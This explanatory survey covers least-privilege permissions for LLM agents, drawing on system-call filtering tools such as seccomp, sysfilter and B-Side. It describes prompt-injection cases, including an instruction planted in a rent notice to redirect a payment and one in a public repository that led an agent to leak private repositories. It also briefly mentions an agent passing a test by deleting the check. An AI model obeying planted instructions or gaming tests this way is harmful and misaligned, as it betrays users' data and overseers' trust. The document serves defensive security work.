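# Deriving minimal tool and permission sets for LLM agents through automated analysis

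## System calls, agent tools and the principle of least privilege

A computer program must go through the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. It does this by making requests known as system calls, which the operating system can block. Security researchers have built tools that analyze a program's code, determine which system calls it needs, and block all others. AI agents raise a similar problem with the tools they use. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor or an email client, and reading their results. It often has far more permissions than its task requires. Researchers have begun to ask whether automated analysis can find the smallest set of tools, files and network destinations that an agent needs to do its job.

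### Least privilege

The aim is much older than AI agents. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". (Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), lecture slides on computer security, reproduces the passage.) Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They added that it leaves fewer programs to check when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege.

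Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system should start from no access and list what it permits, instead of starting from full access and listing what it forbids. When a needed permission is missing, something stops working and somebody complains, but a missing prohibition disrupts nothing, so the security hole may stay open. Unneeded entries in a permission list are also likely to remain, because hardly anyone reports a permission that nobody uses.

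The principle of least privilege includes no procedure for finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions, and practice falls well short of it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test code automatically, had more privileges than they needed. They also cite a security vendor's finding that cloud accounts used about 1% of their permissions.

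### System calls and seccomp filters

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. An ordinary program runs as a process, which can compute with its own memory but cannot reach the disk or the network directly. To do that, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to act on its behalf. Programs use system calls to open files, obtain more memory, accept network connections and start other programs. *sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues) counts 347 system calls in version 5.5 of the Linux kernel on ordinary 64-bit PC processors.

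By default, Linux lets a process attempt any of these calls, even those its code doesn't need. DeMarinis and colleagues examined about 30,000 C and C++ programs from the Debian distribution of Linux and found that roughly 45% never start another program and 65% never listen for network connections. The kernel can block the calls that such programs never use without affecting how they work.

Linux can refuse a process's system calls through a seccomp filter. The process gives the kernel a short set of rules, which the kernel applies to every later system call the process makes. The rules can take into account the call's number and arguments. Depending on the rules, the kernel may allow the call, log it, make it fail with an error, or kill the process. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that child processes inherit the filter, so a program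 cannot escape its restrictions by starting another program. A process also cannot loosen a filter once it is in place. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) explains that an attacker who took over the process could otherwise switch the forbidden calls back on.

One limitation of seccomp filters that directly affects agents is that they cannot follow pointers, which are memory addresses that refer to data stored elsewhere. Because programs pass file names to the kernel as pointers, a filter can detect that a process is trying to open a file but cannot check which file.

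Blocking unused system calls limits the damage an attacker can do through a hijacked program. Suppose a memory bug in a web server lets an attacker run code inside the server's process. The attacker still needs the kernel for almost anything harmful, such as downloading more software or attacking other machines. If the filter blocks the calls that start new programs, the hijacked server cannot start any. Blocking calls also protects the kernel itself. Each system call leads into kernel code, which runs with higher privileges than the program, and some of that code contains bugs. An attacker who exploits one can gain control of the whole machine. When a filter blocks a call, the process cannot reach the bugs behind it, including undiscovered ones.

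System call filters alone do not make a program safe. The Linux kernel documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and leaves the control of a program's logical behaviour and information flow to other mechanisms. Writing a filter by hand is also error-prone because few developers know which calls their program and its libraries make, so tools such as sysfilter compute the list from the compiled code.

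### Agents, tools and MCP servers

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in one repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The test fails because a function that calculates dates gives a wrong answer for leap years.

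The agent's runtime, an ordinary program that calls the language model, first assembles a prompt containing the developer's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a structured request to run the project's tests. The runtime runs them, appends the output to the message list and sends the whole list back to the model. Over the next turns, the model outputs requests to read the test file, read the file with the date function, change a line and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps.

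The model only produces text. The runtime acts on that text to change files and start programs, so it can check each request before carrying it out. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding permission at this point, for each tool call, instead of granting it broadly at the start.

Pirch and colleagues compare agents to operating systems in detail, with tools corresponding to system calls, the runtime to the kernel, and the model to an untrusted user. They examined four open-source agents of the same type as OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose assistant that runs on the user's own machine. A kernel runs at a higher privilege level than the programs it supervises, but all four agents enforced file permissions at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text.

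Many tools come from outside the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting them, and programs that offer tools through it are called MCP servers. According to the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that contains the agent, known as the host, opens a separate connection to each server and is responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent. A server can run on the user's machine, as the protocol's file-system server does when the Claude desktop application launches it, or on a company's computers elsewhere. A local server can have a seccomp filter like any other process on the user's machine, but a remote server makes its system calls on hardware that the user does not control. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.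 They also cite Bühler and colleagues, who found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine and who propose declared access policies as a remedy.

The shell tool runs a line of text as a command, as if the user had typed it into a terminal. Coding agents rely on it heavily to run tests, install libraries and search through files. Granting an agent this one tool is like granting it many, because the shell can start any program installed on the machine.

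An operating system normally gives a program all the rights of the person who starts it. If a developer launches an agent from a terminal and nothing else restricts it, the agent can read the developer's other repositories, saved passwords and private keys. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly states that code generated by an agent can reach whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers.

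Excess permissions are more dangerous in an agent than in most programs because of prompt injection, where the agent mistakes text in the data it reads for an instruction. Because language models draw no inherent distinction between data and instructions, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*).

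Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has both more tools and wider access than its task requires. It connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository alone. In a reported attack on this kind of set-up, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack.

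Some agents start with narrower access. By default, commands run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can write only to the current project and temporary folders and have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can turn these limits off, an option the documentation marks as elevated risk.

### Where a restriction can sit

A developer who wants to give the agent only what it needs to repair the leap-year test can set rules at several layers.

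| Layer | What a rule refers to | A rule for the failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The name of a tool | Offer file reading, file editing and the shell; withhold email and web search |
| Argument | The values passed to a tool | Edit only files in this repository; let the shell run only the test command |
| File or host | The path or network destination that any process tries to reach | Allow writing only in the repository and a temporary folder; allow no outside connections |
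| System call | The number and direct arguments of a request to the kernel | Refuse calls that no test run makes, such as loading a module into the kernel |

Rules about which tools an agent may use are the easiest to write, since repairing a date function, for example, clearly does not require email. But a shell command can also send an email or fetch a web page, so withholding the dedicated tools achieves little unless the shell is restricted too.

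Rules about arguments restrict the shell to particular commands. Codex has a setting of this kind, under which it runs only known-safe read operations on its own and asks the user about commands that could change something. But such rules are matched against the text of a command, not what the command does when it runs. In the example, the permitted test command executes whatever code the test files contain, and the agent is allowed to edit those files, so two seemingly narrow permissions together let it run any code.

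At the file and host layer, the operating system checks access itself, regardless of which program attempts it. On Linux, Codex combines seccomp with bwrap, a program that gives a process a restricted view of the file system. Inside the writable project folder, it keeps the directory with the version history read-only. When a user allows network access and turns on Codex's network rules, those rules also cover any further programs that a command starts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar limits on its own staff's use of Codex, with a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. For the failing test, this layer probably helps the most, since it keeps private keys from leaving the machine even if the agent runs code that nobody foresaw. However, it does not stop the agent from making the test pass by deleting the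 check instead of correcting the date function, because both are permitted writes to the same repository.

System-call rules have the least direct connection to the agent's task. Running the tests and copying a private key both involve opening files and starting programs, and a system-call filter cannot distinguish them because it cannot check file names. The filter still protects the kernel from whatever code the agent runs.

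A developer could write rules for this one test by hand, but would have to guess some of them before the agent starts. If the cause turns out to be an outdated library, for example, the repair needs a connection to a package server. The next task may need different rights. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a read-only token suits summarising issues but is useless for fixing a failing build, where the agent has to change code. For conventional programs, researchers have replaced much of this guesswork with automated analysis that derives filters from the program's code. Can the same analysis also derive minimal permissions for a task like fixing the failing test?

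## What makes a permission set minimal, sufficient or excessive

To judge whether an analysis has found the right permissions, researchers compare two sets. The required set, R, contains the permissions a program or task needs to work. The granted set, G, contains the permissions allowed by a policy, a machine-enforced statement of what a program or agent may do. A permission is missing if it is in R but not in G, and excess if it is in G but not in R.

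A policy is sufficient if it grants every permission the program needs, and tight if it grants few others. It is minimal if it is sufficient but removing any one permission would make it insufficient. An analysis is sound if, under stated assumptions, every policy it produces is sufficient. Sound analyses usually over-approximate, which means they grant more than the program needs because they cannot prove that the extra permissions are unnecessary. Soundness alone does not make an analysis useful, since an analysis that always grants every permission is also sound.

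### Scoring a policy for the failing test

Suppose a developer writes a policy for the agent that has to repair the leap-year test.

| Permission | Required | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files in the repository | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the file with the date function | Yes | Yes |
| Run the test command | Yes | Yes |
| Read the installed libraries | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the temporary folder | Yes | No |
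| Edit the other files in the repository | No | Yes |
| Change the version history | No | Yes |
| Read the developer's other folders | No | Yes |
| Connect to any network address | No | Yes |
| Send email | No | Yes |

The required set R has five permissions, the granted set G has nine, and four are in both, so one required permission is missing and five granted permissions are excess. If the tests write a temporary file, they will keep failing even after the agent corrects the date function.

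Recall is the share of required permissions that the policy grants, here 4/5, or 0.8. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task requires, here 4/9, or about 0.44. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.57. The ordinary average would be 0.62. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a policy cannot score high just by granting everything.

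*B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) uses F1 to compare three tools that compute system-call lists from compiled programs. Across six widely used programs, including the web server Nginx and the database SQLite, the paper's own tool, also called B-Side, averaged 0.81, sysfilter 0.53 and Chestnut 0.31. B-Side missed none of the calls that the programs made during testing, so its recall was 1. At that recall, an F1 of 0.81 corresponds to a precision of roughly 0.68, so about a third of the calls on its lists were excess. Chestnut listed more than 268 calls for each program.

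F1 has a serious weakness as a measure of permissions because it treats missing and excess permissions alike. If the developer removed all five excess permissions but left out the temporary folder, the score would rise to 0.89, but the tests would still fail. If the developer instead added the temporary folder and kept the excess permissions, the agent could finish the job, but the score would be only 0.67.

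### Why the two errors differ in kind

As in Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults, people soon notice a missing permission because work stops, but they don't notice an excess one until somebody abuses it or the agent makes a mistake. For this reason, Thévenon and colleagues call missing system calls unacceptable in production, whereas excess calls only make a filter less strict.

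Finding excess permissions takes a deliberate test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking both that the intended action works and that neighbouring destructive actions fail.

Some researchers therefore don't let success on one measure offset failure on the other. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), a study of agents that choose permissions on screen, counts overly broad access as an error even if the agent completes the task, and also counts refusing necessary access as an error. Where a task involves several groups of permissions, the agent must choose correctly in every group. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, report sufficiency separately from excess, which they weight by potential harm. Both measures are needed because a defence could avoid all excess by denying every request, or be fully sufficient by allowing every request. *Ajar* also sets aside a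 class of permitted calls, which a task is entitled to make but can finish without, and doesn't treat allowing them as a fault.

A policy can also omit permissions the task needs while granting unnecessary ones, and *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* found that policies written by leading models often do.

### Required by which run?

A permission can be "required" by every run of a program, by some possible run, or by one particular run. For example, a backup program might copy a folder to a disk, email its owner if the disk is full, and upload the copy if the owner has set up a remote server. Every run needs to read the folder and write to the disk. Some possible runs also need email, network access or both. A run on a night when the disk is full and there is no remote server needs the folder, the disk and email.

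A program's permissions can be grouped into those every run needs, those a particular run needs, and those at least one possible run needs, with each set containing the one before it. A filter installed before the program starts has to cover the last and largest set. If it covered only what every run needs, the backup program would fail the first time the disk filled up. The set a particular run needs is the smallest that would have worked for it, but nobody knows that set for certain until the run is over.

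Sysfilter and similar tools aim at the largest set. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe sysfilter as approximating the minimum set of system calls that an application requires over its whole lifetime. Researchers usually have to evaluate such tools against observed runs, however. Thévenon and colleagues treated the calls that each program made during its full test suite as the required set. If the tests missed a rare situation, a call that the program needs only then would count as excess. The true precision may therefore be higher than measured, and the true recall may be lower. The same caution applies to *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020), which introduced Chestnut and reported that env, a small command-line utility, used only 20% of the calls that the analysis had detected.

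In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether coding agents need the permissions requested in the instruction files they read in a repository. They run an agent with all the requested permissions, then run it again from the same starting point with one removed. If both results pass the same tests, they class the removed permission as unnecessary for that task, even if the agent used a different method the second time. Success without the permission shows that the task doesn't always require it, but a failed second run is weaker evidence that the permission is needed, since an agent can fail for unrelated reasons.

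### More than one minimal set

Removing permissions one at a time is also complicated when one permission can substitute for another. Suppose the leap-year test fails because of an outdated library. The agent could download a newer version from a package server or copy one from another project on the same machine. An agent with both permissions can still finish the task after losing either one, but not after losing both.

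The task therefore has two minimal sets. Both include reading the repository, changing its library and running the tests. One adds a connection to the package server, and the other adds read access to the second project. Neither is safer in every respect, because the first lets the agent connect outside the machine and the second exposes code unrelated to the task. A benchmark that accepted only the first as correct would give the second a precision and recall of 0.75, although the second is sufficient and has no unnecessary permissions.

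*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines what a task needs as a family of permission sets, each of which allows at least one workable plan. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process them locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, even though the task doesn't need them all. A tool that minimises permissions only after the agent has chosen a plan can therefore return exactly what that plan needs and still allow much more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that fits within the permissions it already has.

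Even a single fixed plan can have several minimal permission sets, because the agent can only request permissions that a service offers. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorise each operation. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had no unique minimal grant. For Google, the figure was 3.2% of tasks built from its services' own resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents have this problem.

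Two permissions, for example, each allow an agent to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One covers 286 operations, of which 144 can change something. The other covers 565, of which 61 can change something. The first is smaller if we count all operations, but the second is smaller if we count only those that can make changes. The two minimal grants for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel differ even more, with one covering 6 operations and the other 265.

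Minimality alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. When Xu offered six leading models a mix of minimal and larger grants, the models chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, because choosing between wider reach and more power to make changes means choosing which risk to accept.

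### What counts as one permission

Scores are comparable only between policies that divide permissions in the same way, because the number of permissions depends on the unit counted. In the policy for the failing test, access to the developer's other folders counted as one excess permission. If those folders held 1,000 files and the policy listed each separately, precision would fall from 0.44 to below 0.01, even though the agent could reach the same data.

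Coarse units can also make a very broad policy minimal. An agent could repair the leap-year test using only the shell, which lets it read files, edit them and run the tests. If permissions are counted by tool name, a policy that grants only the shell is minimal because it has one entry and the task fails without it, even though that entry covers every program on the machine.

Sharma and colleagues give an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent security. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent, which means changing the amount of scheduled payment 7. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect payment 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a policy that lists only tool names must allow both or refuse both. Only a rule about the tool's arguments can separate them. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues,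 makes the same distinction between permission to transfer money and permission to transfer $100 to Bob.

A precise policy may become coarser before it reaches the system that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and recipient correctly, but the credential the agent receives carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver a message to someone else.

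Finer rules do not always separate the access a task needs from the access it doesn't. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that the meaning of a terminal command depends on the current state of its environment as well as its arguments. For example, the effect of the test command changes whenever the agent edits the test files. Finer rules also require more entries, which creates more chances to leave out something the task needs.

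### Why no analysis can be exact

No method can compute R exactly for every program, even with the unit fixed and "required" defined as what some possible run needs. A program that performs a calculation and then opens a network connection needs network access only if the calculation ends. An analysis that could always tell whether such a program needs access could also tell whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

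Many individual programs can be analyzed exactly, but an analysis that must handle every program and always finish will be unable to decide some cases. If it grants the doubtful permission, the policy stays sufficient but may be excessive. Withholding the permission avoids that excess but may break the program. Tools that build system-call filters from code generally grant it. Lists drawn only from observed runs may be insufficient because they omit anything the program did not do in those runs.

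Even tools designed to grant too much rather than too little do not fully guarantee sufficiency. Thévenon and colleagues state that no existing study of compiled programs, including their own, can guarantee it, partly because recovering a program's instructions completely and correctly from its compiled form is undecidable. In their tests, sysfilter and Chestnut each missed calls that the programs made.

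The case for granting a permission when in doubt is weaker for agents, because prompt injection makes excess permissions more dangerous and an agent that lacks a permission can often ask for it instead of crashing. Xu reports that the Model Context Protocol's guidance is to start with minimal permissions and request more when needed.

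## Computing a system-call filter from a program's code

A tool that computes a system-call filter must find every system call a program could make, including those in error-handling code that rarely runs. Static analysis looks for these calls in the program's code without running it. Sysfilter, which DeMarinis and colleagues built for Linux, analyzes compiled programs, so it works without the source code. It gathers all the code a program may use, maps which functions can call which others, lists the system calls in the functions that can run, and installs a filter that blocks the rest.

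### Finding the code that can run

Most programs make few system calls directly. They call shared libraries, such as the standard C library, which make the system calls. Sysfilter therefore reads the list of libraries in the program's file, then the list in each of those libraries, and continues until it finds no new libraries.

Next, sysfilter has to split the machine code into functions and instructions, even though the same bytes could be either instructions or data. It relies on modern compilers to keep instructions and data apart and to record, mainly for error handling, where each function begins and ends. With these records, sysfilter can decode the instructions even if the developer has removed the function names from the file.

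Sysfilter then builds the call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It starts with the functions that run when the program starts or ends, and keeps adding the functions they call until it finds no new ones. Without this step, sysfilter would count the whole C library, which contains code for almost every system call, and the filter would block almost nothing.

### Calls through function pointers

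Some call instructions don't name the function they call. A program can store a function's address in a variable, known as a function pointer, and later call the function at that address. A web server might use one to switch between compressed and uncompressed replies. To find the exact targets of such a call, an analysis would have to work out every value the variable could hold.

Sysfilter avoids that problem by allowing more system calls than the program needs. A program can only call a function through a pointer if its code or data contains the function's address. Sysfilter finds all the functions whose addresses appear there and assumes that a call through any pointer could reach any of them. It requires position-independent code, which the system can load anywhere in memory, because these files list every place where the loader has to fill in an address.

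Sysfilter then shortens the list by removing any function whose address appears only in functions that can never run, along with anything that only the removed function calls. If the file still contains the names and boundaries of its data, it can also discard tables of pointers that no reachable function uses.

For example, a toy program reads a file and prints the text on the screen. Its developer also planned to upload the text to a server and open it in an editor, but finished neither feature.

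| Function | What it does | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | Calls `load` and `setup`, then calls the function that the pointer `show` refers to, then ends | exit |
| `load` | Reads the file | open, read |
| `setup` | Stores the address of `print` in `show`, and the address of `upload` in a second pointer that the program never uses | none |
| `print` | Writes the text to the screen | write |
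| `upload` | Sends the text to a server | socket, connect, sendto |
| `old_menu` | Stores the address of `edit` in a third pointer; nothing calls this function | none |
| `edit` | Starts an editor | execve |

The program needs the exit, open, read and write system calls. An analysis that ignored function pointers would reach only `main`, `load` and `setup`. Its list would omit write, so the filter would stop the program when it tried to print.

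An analysis that treats every stored address as a possible target of the call through `show` adds `print`, `upload` and `edit`. The list grows to eight system calls, including one that starts other programs. Sysfilter's pruning removes `edit`, because its address appears only in `old_menu`, which never runs. But `upload` stays because `setup` runs and stores its address, so the final list has seven system calls. Recall is 1, but precision is 4/7, or about 0.57, and the filter allows the program to open network connections, which it never does.

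More precise methods exist, but each has a drawback. One of Chestnut's tools analyzes source code during compilation and assumes that a call through a pointer can reach only functions whose argument and return types match the call. This would not help in the toy program if `print` and `upload` both take text and return nothing. The functions for reading and writing files also have matching types, so a program that calls one of them through a pointer is allowed to use both.

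Comparing types can also remove functions the program needs. C programmers often treat one piece of data as several different types. In *PhaseSeed*, Palit, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis (2025) found that four of the eight programs they tested do this to imitate inheritance, and that all eight use pointers with no specific type. They warn that matching argument types could therefore make the call graph unsound.

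Another method, pointer analysis, tracks which addresses each variable could hold. In the toy program, it could establish that `show` only refers to `print`, which would give exactly the right four calls. In large programs, analyses usually save time by treating all calls to a function as one. If `setup` filled both pointers through one helper function, such an analysis would list both `print` and `upload` as possible targets of each pointer. When Palit and colleagues ran a standard pointer analysis on the web server Nginx, it found an average of 372 possible targets per pointer.

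Pointer analysis is also slow. According to *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, an earlier tool that used pointer analysis raised Nginx's compile time from about 1 minute to 83 minutes. Chestnut compares types instead, which added about 8 seconds and found a similar set of calls.

In *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much function pointers enlarge the list of allowed system calls for 100 common Linux programs. Their analysis allowed 87 system calls per program on average, 39 of them because of a path that included a call through a pointer. None of the programs made any of those calls during testing. Some may still be necessary, since Zhan and colleagues note that they may occur only in rare conditions, but the result suggests that unnecessary calls added because of function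 pointers could make up as much as 45% of a typical list.

Machine learning has recently improved predictions of which functions a pointer call can reach. *NeuCall*, introduced in *Resolving Indirect Calls in Binary Code via Cross-Reference Augmented Graph Neural Networks* (2025), predicted these targets in compiled programs with an F1 score of 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for an older method based on types and 73.1% for one that tracks values. For a filter, however, avoiding missed targets matters more than avoiding extra ones. *iResolveX* (2026) scores each possible target and drops those below an adjustable threshold. A threshold of zero keeps every candidate, and raising it removes unlikely targets but risks losing real ones.

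### Working out which call a program makes

Once it has the call graph, sysfilter looks for system-call instructions in the functions that can run. On ordinary 64-bit PC processors, every system call uses the same instruction, and the program selects the call by first putting a number in a particular register, a small storage slot in the processor. For example, 0 means read and 1 means write. The number is usually a constant loaded just before the instruction. Sysfilter works backwards through the function to find every constant that could be in the register.

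Finding the system-call number is harder when one function chooses it and another executes the system-call instruction. For example, the C library's general `syscall()` function takes a number and makes the corresponding call. Such functions are known as wrappers, and their own code doesn't show which numbers they will receive. Collecting every number that any code passes to a wrapper can add unneeded calls to the filter, because a library may contain many callers that the program never reaches.

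Sysfilter treats `syscall()` as a special case and looks for the system-call number at each place that calls it. If the number comes from memory, or if a pointer might target `syscall()`, sysfilter stops or issues a warning because its list of system calls might be incomplete. DeMarinis and colleagues found that this kind of code prevented a result for two of the Debian programs they studied, the emulator Qemu and the testing tool stress-ng. Both can make arbitrary system calls by design.

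Wrappers are more common outside C. Go programs, for instance, have their own wrappers and pass system-call numbers through memory. Thévenon and colleagues designed B-Side largely to handle such cases. It uses symbolic execution, running code with symbols in place of unknown values. B-Side starts shortly before a system-call instruction and runs forward to it. If the register then holds a definite number rather than a symbol, B-Side records it; otherwise, it tries again from further back.

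Suppose one branch of a function chooses `read`, another chooses `open`, and both lead to the same system-call instruction. B-Side follows both branches back from that instruction and records both system-call numbers, even if the code stores one of them in memory first. Running the whole program symbolically from the start would take far too long because the number of possible paths grows quickly.

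To find wrappers, B-Side first does a quick check of each function that contains a system-call instruction. To save time, it symbolically executes only the functions that look like wrappers, starting from the beginning of each. If the system-call number is still unknown at the instruction, it must have come from outside the function, so the function is a wrapper. B-Side then searches backwards for the number from the places that call the wrapper.

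Chestnut's tool for compiled programs also searches backwards, but in the published tests it stopped after 30 instructions. Its developers considered that limit sufficient, while Thévenon and colleagues say it is too short for many programs. They also say that Chestnut recognises the standard C library's wrapper but not those of Go or Musl, an alternative C library.

### Libraries and programs chosen at run time

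A program can load more libraries while it runs, for example when a user turns on a plug-in. The library's name may come from a settings file, so it may not appear in the program's code. In its Debian study, sysfilter could determine the name for only about 37% of these loading requests. Sysfilter reads the relevant settings file for one common case, the C library's system for looking up user and host names. For other libraries, the person running sysfilter can supply a list.

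B-Side also requires the user to name these libraries. Thévenon and colleagues consider this acceptable because fewer than 10% of the 557 programs they tested load libraries this way. The static part of Chestnut assumes that a program loads no libraries at run time and starts no other programs. If a program does either, users have to run it and record its calls.

When one program starts another, the new program inherits the first one's filter, so that filter must also allow every system call the new program needs. Sysfilter can give both programs the combined list, or start with that list and remove the calls that are no longer needed when the second program starts. Either way, some programs get more permissions than they need. Sysfilter must also know which programs could be started, but it could work out the name in only about 30% of cases.

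### Installing the filter

Sysfilter combines the system-call numbers from all reachable instructions into one list and turns that list into a seccomp filter. It adds a small library to the program, which installs the filter before the program's main code runs. The filter first checks the processor mode, because the same number can stand for different calls in 32-bit and 64-bit programs. It then checks whether the call's number is on the list, and if it isn't, the kernel ends the process. In tests with Nginx, the filter reduced requests handled per second by at most 6% when the kernel translated the rules into machine code.

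Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) point out in *SysComb* that B-Side produces a list of system calls but doesn't install a filter. They also criticise sysfilter, Chestnut and similar tools for using one filter for the whole run.

DeMarinis and colleagues ran sysfilter on 33,829 Debian programs, and it successfully analyzed 30,398 of them, or about 90%. Half of those needed 90 or fewer of the kernel's 347 system calls, and none needed more than 215. But even `/bin/false`, which does nothing except report failure, had 40 calls on its list, mostly because of the code that loads libraries. Chestnut's source-code tool leaves out start-up code and counts only the calls that the program's main and exit functions can reach. It listed only 3 calls for the similarly trivial `true`, while Chestnut's tool for compiled programs listed 32.

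### How precise the tools are

Thévenon and colleagues tested B-Side, sysfilter and Chestnut on six popular programs, and B-Side had the highest F1 score on every one. Its F1 averaged 0.81 (range 0.78 to 0.88), against 0.53 for sysfilter (0.35 to 0.62) and 0.31 for Chestnut (0.24 to 0.36). Each program's required set consisted of the system calls it made while running its test suite, as recorded by the utility strace.

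Such test suites can leave much code untested. When Chestnut's developers measured test coverage for Redis and Memcached, two of the same programs, the tests ran only 77% of the lines. But gaps in the tests would lower the measured precision of all three tools, so they are unlikely to explain why B-Side did so much better.

Chestnut's low score of 0.31 may not reflect how well it can do. It listed more than 268 calls for each of the six programs, but *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* reports that Chestnut's tool for compiled programs listed only 106 for Nginx, 102 for SQLite and 93 for Redis. A gap that large suggests that Chestnut's results depend heavily on the version or set-up.

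Thévenon and colleagues also ran the tools on 557 Debian programs. Some were dynamically linked, meaning they use shared libraries, and others were static, with all library code built into the program's own file.

| | B-Side | Sysfilter | Chestnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs analyzed (of 557) | 441 | 109 | 310 |
| Average calls listed | 43 | 95 | 271 |
| Dynamically linked programs analyzed (of 326) | 214 | 108 | 306 |
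| Average calls listed | 55 | 96 | 274 |
| Static programs analyzed (of 231) | 227 | 1 | 4 |
| Average calls listed | 32 | 24 | 28 |

The overall averages of 43, 95 and 271 exaggerate B-Side's advantage, because each covers only the programs its tool could analyze. B-Side's average includes 227 static programs, which tend to have short lists, and the other tools failed on almost all of them. The averages for dynamically linked programs are a fairer comparison, but they still cover different programs. Chestnut analyzed at least 92 that B-Side did not, and if B-Side tended to fail on more complicated programs, its average would look better than it should.

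The sample was also unusual because Thévenon and colleagues chose programs whose own files contain a system-call instruction, whereas most C programs leave those instructions to the C library. This probably helps explain why sysfilter analyzed only 20% of these programs but about 90% of those in its own study. The static programs were another obstacle because sysfilter requires position-independent code, which static programs often lack.

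To achieve its precision, B-Side needed 7 to 25 minutes for each of the six popular programs and up to 12 gigabytes of memory. It failed on 112 of the dynamically linked Debian programs because the analysis did not finish within three hours. Sysfilter took about 30 seconds for a typical program in its own study.

Tools that have the source code can avoid some of these difficulties. *KubeCap* (2026) analyzes the source code of programs that run in containers, which are isolated environments that share the host's kernel. It finds the function where the container actually starts and follows calls from there, because scanning all the libraries would add a very large number of unnecessary calls. But cloud providers, for example, often have only the compiled versions of their customers' programs. *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs* (2026) reports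 that pointer calls remain difficult to resolve in compiled programs without type information.

### What soundness depends on

DeMarinis and colleagues describe sysfilter's list as complete, meaning it includes every call the program could make with any input. Thévenon and colleagues do not claim this for B-Side. The lists from sysfilter, B-Side and Chestnut are certain to be sufficient only if several assumptions hold.

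| Tool | Assumptions | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sysfilter | The code is position-independent and separate from data, with records of where functions begin and end; the user supplies any libraries and programs that the tool cannot identify; call numbers are constants set in the same function or passed directly to `syscall()` | The tool may refuse to produce a list, issue a warning, or miss required calls |
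| Chestnut, for compiled programs | The call graph is correct; each call number appears within 30 instructions; the program loads no libraries at run time and starts no other programs | The list may lack required calls, which users must add after recording real runs |
| B-Side | The disassembler finds all the code and function boundaries; the method for detecting wrappers works; the user names all libraries loaded at run time | The list may lack required calls |

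B-Side also needs to finish in time, but a timeout is less dangerous than a seemingly complete list that lacks a required call. The user knows when a timeout has left them without a list, whereas a program with an incomplete list may run normally for months before the filter stops it.

Chestnut's developers found an example when they tested sysfilter on three static programs, which it was not designed to handle. Sysfilter listed only 12 calls for the database Redis, fewer than Redis made in their tests. Without pruning, it listed 74. Pruning had removed the program's main function, and with it almost everything the program does. The developers did not establish whether this was a programming error or a more general flaw in the method.

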